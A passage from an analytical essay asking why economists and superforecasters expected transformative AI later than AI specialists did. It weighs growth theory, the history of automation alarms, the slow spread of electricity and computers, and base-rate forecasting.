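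Nordhaus's approach was a sensible way to check the claim that computing was already transforming the economy, but it is much weaker as a forecast about machines that nobody had built yet. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy heading for full automation and one that will never get there produce nearly the same statistics for 75 years when automation follows past patterns. A technology that arrives suddenly could leave even less warning. Capital's share of private business income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, and the recent rise could be the start of a trend or a fluctuation. In 2022, an economist could reasonably have used Nordhaus's results to doubt that explosive growth would occur in the following decade, but not to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

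### What full automation would change

Economists also knew that the same theory can predict explosive growth. In an ordinary economy, adding machines eventually stops helping because there are too few people to work alongside them. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears, and output depends only on the number and quality of the machines.

In an example using some of Jones and Tonetti's figures, an economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of its machinery wears out each year, and the machinery is worth 2.5 times annual output. Investment adds 8% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5%, so the economy would grow by 3% a year if it were fully automated. If machines then became twice as productive, investment would add 16% and growth would rise to 11%. If their productivity doubled again, growth would be 27%. In an economy that still needed people, better machines would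 raise output, but the shortage of labour would prevent this kind of acceleration.

Automating research has an even stronger effect. Let A be the stock of useful knowledge and suppose machines do all the research. Aghion and colleagues describe a simple case:

rate of change of A = A^(1 + φ).

If φ is zero, knowledge grows at a constant rate. If φ is above zero, each discovery makes the next one come faster, and A becomes infinite on a definite date. In practice, growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equation stopped it. If φ is below zero, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough that growth slows, even with machines doing all the work.

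Several authors have discussed in detail how explosive growth could follow if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), first circulated in 2020, reviews the models. Tom Davidson wrote a report on explosive growth for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2021, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. All of them use the ordinary tools of growth economics, so an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth is relying on a view of how far automation will go as well as on standard theory.

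Even full automation might not be enough. Aghion and colleagues point out that new ideas may be hard to find for machines as well as people, and that physical processes have limits no intelligence can remove. Computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. If energy is essential and hard to improve, it becomes the new bottleneck. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, argued separately in 2025 that bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

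### Objections to fitting the model to the past

Another criticism is that although weak links have governed growth so far, the past pace of automation is not a guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writes that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little specific to AI and that an economist ten years earlier would have recognised its parts. He suggests several changes.

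In the model, new ideas improve machines in general. Coey expects inventors to aim at the bottlenecks instead, since whoever removes one stands to earn the most. Firms surely do behave this way, but they had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. Coey's objection works only if AI makes inventors much better at automating the hard tasks.

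Coey also proposes counting AI systems as digital workers, which companies can add by investing. That would relieve the shortage of people, the main limit on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. But capital in that model can already replace labour completely in any task machines can do, so counting some of that capital as labour would not change much by itself. The forecast would change if AI soon became able to do many more tasks.

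Coey's strongest point is that Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly research produces ideas using data from decades when people did nearly all of the thinking. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change the relationship between research and ideas. The model also treats all ideas as one stock, so it cannot represent AI systems that mainly improve AI. Coey concedes that these extensions are much easier to propose than to model.

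Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the historical data don't show whether machines will ever take over the last few tasks, so they tried three endings. But they use the historical pace for the decades before the ending, and the specialists disagree with that choice.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% that year. The blogger says that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are not human labour, and that their different expectations about robots probably account for nearly all of the difference over growth.

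That seems roughly right about where the disagreement is, though the elasticity would still matter for energy and materials. It leaves the factual question of how soon machines will do physical and personal work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that people will probably keep for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any such job that growth requires, partly on the assumption that rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work. That assumption is the least certain step in the argument, because cheap, reliable robots also require hardware, factories and maintenance.

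A growth model that leaves out a bottleneck could predict too much growth or too little, according to one speaker on Epoch After Hours, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI. If the bottleneck will still be there after AI arrives, growth will be slower than the model predicts. But if it held the economy back in the past and AI removes it, forecasts based on past growth will be too low.

### Small effects or late arrival?

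The theory explains the gap over economic growth fairly well. Someone who believes in weak links would forecast less growth than the AI specialists from the same technology, as the economists did in Karger and colleagues' survey. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, takes a more extreme version of this position. Its author expects an intelligence explosion but doubts that a rich country could grow much faster than 3%, because sustaining even that rate is hard.

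The weak-link argument is a poor explanation of late dates for the technology itself. Jones, perhaps the argument's best-known defender, said in June 2026 that AI able to do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer was either already here or would be within five years. Conversable Economist also accepts that capabilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task counts as automated only when firms find it cheaper to use a machine. AI could therefore be able to do a job for years while the model still assigned that job to people, even without the usual delays in adopting new technology.

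Growth theory could make a forecaster expect advanced AI later in two ways. If a survey defines advanced AI by its economic impact, anyone who expects small effects has to give a late date, however capable they expect the technology to be. Bottlenecks could also slow AI research. If progress depends on chips, electricity and long experiments, automating programming and mathematics will speed it up less than in proportion to the number of AIs doing the research. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. But in 2022 AI was improving quickly with people doing the research, and the bottleneck argument gave no reason to expect that progress to stop.

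The theory also doesn't explain why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. It fits their doubts about very fast growth better, but most of them were not growth economists, and the surveys don't show how many were thinking of weak links. Some economists and superforecasters may have concluded from 150 years of steady growth that no single technology is very special, and therefore that powerful AI must be far away. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because growth also stayed near 2% while computers became 100 million times more powerful.

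## The record of past automation alarms

For two centuries people have warned that machines would put much of the population out of work, but it hasn't happened yet. Economists know this history well, and it may have made them quick to discount similar warnings about AI. *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes economists who attributed dire job forecasts to ignorance of past technological revolutions.

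### Two centuries of warnings

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first thought that machinery helped everyone by making goods cheaper. But in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821, he argued that replacing labour with machines was "often very injurious" to workers. In his example, a capitalist pays £13,000 a year in wages, and his workers make goods worth £15,000. That covers the next year's wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. The others make only £7,500 worth of goods, so after taking his usual £2,000 profit he has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, since he owns a machine worth £7,500, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

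Nassau Senior replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that machinery could lower the general level of wages in only two cases, one of them Ricardo's. He thought one case had only temporary effects and the other never seemed to occur.

John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), but he expected the problem to pass. He predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. He was about right on living standards but wrong on working hours, since full-time employees still work more than thirty hours a week. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, called the prediction about working hours far off the mark. Keynes had underestimated how much more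 people would want to buy.

The fear returned with computers. President Kennedy said in 1962 that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade (Washington Times, 2026). In 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists argued in "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum to President Johnson, that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with very few workers. They asked for a guaranteed income. A national commission on automation disagreed in 1966, blaming unemployment mainly on weak demand and concluding that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Unemployment had already fallen from about 5% in 1964 to below 4%, although tax cuts and the Vietnam War helped.

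In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs employers could automate, though many people misread the figure as a forecast of unemployment. Far fewer than half of American jobs have disappeared since. Karger and colleagues describe Frey and Osborne's framework as still the standard baseline for classifying jobs by exposure to computers.

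Of the four, only "The Triple Revolution" clearly predicted mass unemployment and got it wrong. Ricardo described how machinery could harm workers, Keynes expected technological unemployment to be temporary, and Frey and Osborne measured how exposed jobs were to automation. The usual story of repeated failed predictions is therefore too simple.

### Why the work did not run out

Economists see the lump-of-labour fallacy in these alarms. *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) explains this as the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. If it did, every task a machine took over would leave less for people. Investors often make the same criticism. Fortune (2026) reports that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made it when he dismissed the AI "job apocalypse" as a "complete fantasy".

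The amount of work isn't fixed, partly because machines lower prices. Suppose a machine lets each worker produce twice as much and the price of the product halves. If ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, then sales grow by a factor of 2^ε and employment in the industry changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1). Employment rises by 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 29% at 0.5. Demand for food responds little to price, which is why farming lost so many workers, but the industries that sold other things hired more.

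Many of those workers did jobs that hadn't existed before. The MIT economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in April 2026 Bank of America's economists used 85 years of labour market data to reject what they called the "Armageddon narrative" about AI.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this into a model in which automation moves tasks from people to machines while inventors and firms create new tasks that people do better. Demand for labour holds up if new tasks arrive about as fast as machines take over old ones, which the model does not guarantee. They estimate that the two roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but that automation has outpaced new tasks since the late 1980s.

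### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Part of the growth was unrelated to AI, because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance.

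In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa gives several reasons, besides regulation and malpractice insurance, why image-reading software didn't replace radiologists. Most models look for a single condition in one type of image, and their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. A 2012 study of three hospitals also found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

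Reading scans faster can even create more work. When Vancouver General Hospital switched from film to digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. In the United States, where hospitals were making the same change, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in Hinton's audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosis from his advice to stop training doctors. Hinton was an expert on the first but not the second. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

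That is a fair defence. Hinton's advice about careers was wrong, but his five-year forecast for the technology was early by perhaps five years. Knowable Magazine now describes AI as matching or exceeding physicians' performance. The head of New York's public hospitals says AI could already replace many radiologists, though AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* quotes him to disagree.

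Gans concludes that the outcome should make people more confident that AI won't displace humans, because radiology was a job at clear risk. This goes too far, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and most office workers have no such protection. Mousa herself gives a counterexample in content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

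### Jobs and capabilities

Hinton's prediction specified a skill and a date, whereas the earlier alarms were mostly about employment. The machines usually did work, but employment can hold up even when they do. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a 1978 BBC programme that raised concerns about driverless tractors and warehouses without staff. Driverless tractors are now on sale and some warehouses run with hardly any people, but there are still plenty of jobs.

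An economist could reasonably conclude from this history that AI would probably not cause mass unemployment soon, but not that human-level AI was far away. If anything, the history shows that a technology can do what its inventors promised without causing the job losses people feared. The record of false alarms is therefore a weak explanation for late AGI forecasts, except where a survey defined AGI by its effect on jobs.

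The earlier machines also took over only some of the work. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies the labour market for doctors, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a job survives until AI can do all of its tasks. He compares radiologists with accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their arithmetic. Herpfer thinks most jobs will be reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI doesn't become something like AGI, which is what the AI specialists were forecasting.

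The amount of work isn't fixed, but if AI can do new tasks as soon as they appear, extra demand may lead firms to buy more computing power rather than hire more people. People could probably still find something to do, but their wages might be low. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $1, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than that. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* identifies the deeper disagreement as whether AI will settle into assisting people, as past technologies did, or keep advancing until it can do essentially all valuable work.

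The number of failed alarms is weak evidence about a machine that leaves no tasks to people. The alarms failed for largely the same reason, that the machines of the time left most tasks to people, so five failures are not five independent pieces of evidence.

### Lasting losses and early dissent

Even when an alarm about automation was wrong about total employment, it could be right about workers in a particular trade, some of whom lost out for a generation. Power looms destroyed the trade of Britain's handloom weavers, and the economic historian Robert Allen found that British real wages barely grew in the first four decades of the nineteenth century, although output per worker rose substantially. Senior thought that replacing farm workers with horses and cattle was always good in the end, but even he accepted that the change generally caused distress. In the United States, as Quartz (2026)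 notes, automation and globalisation have eliminated many middle-skill jobs.

A few economists argued early on that full automation would break the pattern. In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. Anton Korinek took the possibility seriously well before most of his colleagues, and the Oman Observer still calls him an outlier for considering that AI might become better than people at every task. In 2022 he and a co-author concluded that a society phasing out work should start with the least productive workers, provided they got little from their jobs besides pay. In his later model of an economy with AGI, which Karger and colleagues summarise, wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Economic theory in the early 2020s therefore allowed for a break with the past, but most economists gave it little attention.

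### Traces in the forecasts

There is good evidence that economists use this history when they talk about jobs. *Mass unemployment induced by AI would be unprecedented* calls them "allergic" to the lump-of-labour fallacy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein found them quite sceptical of mass joblessness. Gans and Herpfer both draw explicit lessons from the radiologists.

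There is much less evidence that the record of failed alarms shaped economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked for written reasons and used a language model, with human checks, to find the most common ones. When forecasting how many people will work, economists mostly weighed the jobs AI would take against workers moving to other occupations, including new ones. Economists probably learned this new-tasks argument partly from past automation alarms, but the failed alarms themselves don't appear among the main themes. One economist mentioned Keynes's fifteen-hour week, but suggested that it "may not be far off".

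The table gives median forecasts of the American labour force participation rate in 2050. This rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Economists (LEAP) | 60.0% | 55.0% |
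| AI specialists (LEAP) | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer scientists (LEAP) | 59.3% | 50.0% |

Economists' forecasts don't suggest that past alarms had made them dismissive. In the main study, they expected slightly fewer people to keep working than the specialists did overall, and about the same number if progress is rapid. LEAP's specialists and computer scientists did expect larger losses from rapid progress, by three to five percentage points. But the economists still expected substantial losses. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to 55% to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs.

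Superforecasters relied on history more openly, but mostly on past growth rates. One argued that the poor would gain even from transformative AI, because trade and comparative advantage "have held since the dawn of humanity". Another expected AGI to have displaced humans by 2050 and gave a median forecast of zero for the participation rate.

These answers date from late 2025 and early 2026, when economists were already taking AI more seriously, so past alarms may have influenced them more in 2022. The economists' remarks quoted here are also recent, and nearly all of them are about employment rather than when AI would be able to do people's jobs.

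## The slow spread of earlier technologies

Economists may have expected AI's effects to come late because they focused on its adoption. Karger and colleagues write that computer scientists build the benchmarks that track what AI can do, whereas economists study how it spreads. Earlier inventions took decades to spread. An economist who expected the same of AI could accept everything the specialists believed about the technology and still forecast ordinary growth.

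The usual comparison is with general-purpose technologies, inventions that nearly every industry can use, such as steam power, electricity and the computer.

### Electric motors in the factory

The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, dates from the 1870s, and Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. Yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David gave these figures in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which tried to explain the delay.

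In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was working. The first factories to go electric mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

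The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up cheap single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, and the owner of a still-usable steam-era factory had little reason to tear it down. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David estimates that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration.

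*MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, a post on the economist Brad DeLong's blog, makes the usual argument that electricity paid off only after firms made complementary investments in new layouts, skills and business models. Steam was no quicker. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that it took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity figures. Another, simpler reason for the delay, according to the IMF (2025), is that steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise national productivity much.

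### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the growth economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had used computers since the 1950s, and IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981, but the productivity boom came only in the late 1990s. Firms had to reorganise for computers, as they had for motors, but this time they mostly changed their administration.

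Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, written before ChatGPT. AI was already improving fast, but productivity growth had fallen by at least half from the previous decade. They thought the most likely explanation was that firms had not yet made the complementary investments. They later named the pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

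Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have developed a better way of working, but national accounts mostly don't record that as investment. The next year they return to production, and the new methods raise output to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third in one year, which overstates the improvement because the statistics leave out the investment that produced it.

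In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software would put the level of American total factor productivity in 2017 nearly 16% above the official figure.

The J-curve is a good reason to expect little from AI at first, but not in the long run, since the curve eventually turns up. Its inventors expected AI to be a major source of economic growth.

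### How long is the lag?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

That average is probably too long for a forecast about the United States, because it includes poor countries that got many technologies generations late. But Comin and Hobijn measured the time to adoption, and the factories David studied show that the gains can come long after a firm buys its first motor.

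AI Frontiers puts the lag at 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. Even these figures depend on when the clock starts. Twenty years is roughly right for computers if one counts from the first microprocessor in 1971, but counting from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s gives more than 40. AI has the same problem:

| Starting point | Payoff with a 20-year lag | Payoff with a 40-year lag |
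|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 2032 | 2052 |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 2042 | 2062 |
| 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2070 |

Karger and colleagues' long-range growth question covered 2045 to 2049. Someone relying on the history of earlier technologies could expect the economic gains from AI well before that period or decades after it, because the history is much stronger evidence that there will be a lag than of how long it will last.

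### What economists wrote in the 2026 study

The economists in that study gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median growth forecast was an ordinary 2.5%. Karger and colleagues looked for a way to reconcile the two in the economists' written explanations. Economists most often said that AI would spread unevenly and with a delay, and they compared this to the spread of electrification, cars and personal computers. Some thought part of the delay would come from firms spending on computing power and data centres before productivity rose. One economist described the J-curve almost exactly and expected a delayed boom by 2050.

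This is the most direct evidence that the history of technology shaped economists' forecasts. But people can choose a number first and find a reason for it afterward, and extending the recent trend also gives 2.5%.

It is less clear that slow adoption explains why economists forecast less growth than AI specialists did. Up to 2030 the two groups gave the same growth forecast, so the specialists presumably expected a delay too. For the late 2040s, both groups' median forecast of TFP growth under rapid AI progress was 2.5% a year. The economists' median should have been lower if they simply thought firms would take longer to use AI well. The most optimistic quarter of specialists expected at least 5%, compared with at least 3% for the most optimistic quarter of economists. Those specialists may have expected faster adoption than everyone else did, but the typical economist and the typical specialist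 don't seem to have disagreed about it.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known version of the argument comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will change society through the same slow steps as earlier inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

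Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion, which they define more narrowly than most economists, is the change in organisations, laws and norms that makes the use productive. In legal work, a model that passes the bar exam belongs to the first stage. Narayanan wrote in slides for a 2025 talk at the World Bank that a lawyer's "job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day". Somebody still has to build a research tool that doesn't make up cases, lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and firms and courts have to change their procedures.

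Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and better models remove only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is well known. They also think AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest.

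Many readers took the essay as a prediction that AI progress would stall, and interest in it rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this reading a month later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view. When supporters of faster timelines asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

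Their position is therefore consistent with the AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026, but it gives almost no support to anyone who expected such proofs to come late.

They have since given more weight to one exception. They conceded in a footnote to the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that the framework holds unless and until such a discontinuity occurs. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement.

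The same announcement treats bottlenecks as less fixed. If AI finds drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, Kapoor and his colleagues want to know whether the trials could be faster too. They still believe that the speed of human and organisational change matters more than the speed of AI progress. But if governments and firms can shorten the delays, the 40 years that electricity took are a weaker guide to how quickly AI will spread.

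### A billion users

The obvious reply is that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. The available measures give very different impressions:

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion | September 2026 |
| American businesses using AI | Below 10% in most sectors | May 2026 |
| American adults using generative AI | 40% | 2025 |
| Share of American work hours in which people use it | 0.5–3.5% | 2025 |
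| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion | End of 2025 |

OpenAI published the user figure in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, announced the revenue figure in January 2026. The business figure comes from AI Frontiers' summary of Census Bureau data, and the figures for adults and work hours come from Narayanan's slides.

The reply is clearly right about user numbers. About one person in seven uses OpenAI's products every week, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, while only a few per cent of American homes had electric light eighteen years after Edison's first power stations. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the first two months, when it took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, but the slowdown didn't last.

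A better argument for slow adoption is that people can have access to a technology without using it. OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight because they already have phones and internet connections, whereas Edison had to lay cables before he could supply electricity. But almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in 2024, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Similarly, most American doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said they use AI, but that includes software that transcribes their notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

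The figures for work hours show how wide use can coexist with a small effect. Narayanan's slides convert them into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done in the hours when they use AI:

productivity gain = share of hours with AI × gain in those hours = 3.5% × 25% ≈ 0.9%.

If the share of hours worked with AI rose to 20%, the total gain would still be only 5%, or about half a percentage point a year over a decade. For a much larger gain, people would have to use AI for most of their work, or firms would have to reorganise so that each hour with AI yields far more. Manufacturers reorganised in this way when they gave every machine its own motor.

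AI use is also shallow outside work. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" because most people know it as a better search engine or a way to make funny pictures. Lambert, himself an AI researcher, thinks the AI revolution could take a century.

Revenue is probably the best evidence that AI is spreading fast, because people who pay for a product tend to use it. OpenAI's revenue of $20 billion, some of it from abroad, is still less than 0.1% of American GDP. But it was about $2 billion in 2023, so it has roughly tripled each year, and three more years at that pace would take it above 1.5% of GDP. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. Few industries keep tripling for long, but AI's small share of GDP today is weak evidence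 that its share will still be small in 2030.

Changing a default can also change habits quickly. Few people chose thinking models when they had to select them from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began picking the model automatically. The barrier here was bad product design, and one release removed most of it.

### Could AI do its own integration work?

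Unlike the dynamo, which couldn't redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work needed to adopt it. AI Frontiers describes how AI might automate compliance and speed up regulatory approvals. AI could also connect old databases, rewrite a company's software and train the staff.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made a stronger version of this argument, in which future AI works like a remote employee. An employer would give it an account and a list of tasks without needing to reorganise the firm. American employers hire about five million people a month, and a new hire normally becomes useful within weeks or months rather than decades. If AI fits into the jobs people do now, the history of electricity may be the wrong comparison.

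The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. But even an AI that could do everything would still face the licensing and insurance rules that already slow AI's use in radiology.

How much AI could shorten the lag depends on what causes it. Suppose adoption takes 20 years, ten of them for technical and administrative work and ten for passing laws, waiting for contracts to expire and putting up buildings. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 11 years. If technical and administrative work made up nine-tenths of the delay, the same speed-up would cut the total to less than four years. Nobody has a good estimate of that share, and it must vary a lot between industries. A software start-up has almost no old systems or practices to replace,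 and a start-up built around AI can also take customers from older firms that never reorganise.

So far, AI companies are hiring people to fit their models into customers' operations. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do this. This suggests that AI couldn't yet do the job alone in 2025, but it doesn't show that AI never will.

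### Can slow adoption delay the technology itself?

If AI developers can make progress without depending on adoption, a long lag between a capability and its economic effect is not a reason to expect the capability itself to arrive late.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption limits innovation to some extent. Narayanan writes in his slides that this is because AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades because developers needed experience on real roads. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, progress comes from going back and forth between research and real use. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory.

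The argument is plausible for driving, nursing or running a business, which can be fully tested only in the real world. It fits mathematics and programming poorly, because a computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, and AI improved enormously in those fields without institutions having to adapt first. Kapoor and colleagues accept that progress on such tasks has been rapid but see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers in 2026, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

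A forecaster in 2022 could therefore have used the history of technology to argue that AI would take a long time to master the last and messiest human skills. That would have been a reasonable argument for doubting AGI by 2030, but the slow spread of electric motors is too weak as evidence to justify a probability of only 1%. There is also little sign that superforecasters reasoned this way. In the 2026 study, they relied mostly on past growth rates. The economists did write about slow diffusion, but they gave rapid AI progress about the same probability as the specialists did.

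The slow spread of earlier technologies matters much more when a question defines its milestone by impact, as the follow-up to the 2022 tournament partly did. Forecasters who expect a 20-year lag between a technology and its impact have to date such a milestone up to 20 years later than they otherwise would, even if the necessary technology already exists.

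## Base rates of overhyped technologies

Many technologies that enthusiasts called revolutionary arrived late or never. A forecaster who puts AI in that group will expect it to be late too, even without a theory of growth or adoption. This explanation fits superforecasters better than economists, because superforecasters start from past cases on almost every question.

### How a superforecaster works

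Forecasters who take the outside view start from the base rate and then adjust it, usually modestly, for whatever is special about the case.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, answered a LEAP question about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland first checked the question's exact wording and the starting figure of 0.27%. He then looked at how other technologies had spread, decided that driverless cars were near the start of the steep part of the usual adoption curve, and assumed that their share would double every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027, and three more give 17.3% for 2030. Finally, he did a "pre-mortem", in which he imagined that the forecast had failed and looked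 for reasons, such as an accident that might turn regulators against the cars. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, and Mayland suspects that he gave more weight than the experts did to regulation and physical obstacles.

Forecasting from base rates works well on geopolitical questions because the status quo usually holds and news reports make change look likelier than it is. Suppose 5% of the governments in some region fall each year. A forecaster who gives every government a 5% chance of falling gets an average Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. Another forecaster reads alarming news about each country, says 30% every time, and averages 0.11, which is more than twice as bad.

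Governments also provide hundreds of comparable cases, and forecasters find out within months whether they were right. There are no past cases of AGI, so the forecaster has to decide what AI resembles, and that choice can matter more than all the later adjustments.

### Which failures forecasters had in mind

Sceptics usually cite one of four precedents. AI went through "winters" in the 1970s and late 1980s, when early systems disappointed their backers and funding collapsed. Self-driving cars were supposed to be common by about 2020. Fusion power has seemed a few decades away since the 1950s. People have been predicting human-level AI for as long as the field has existed. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

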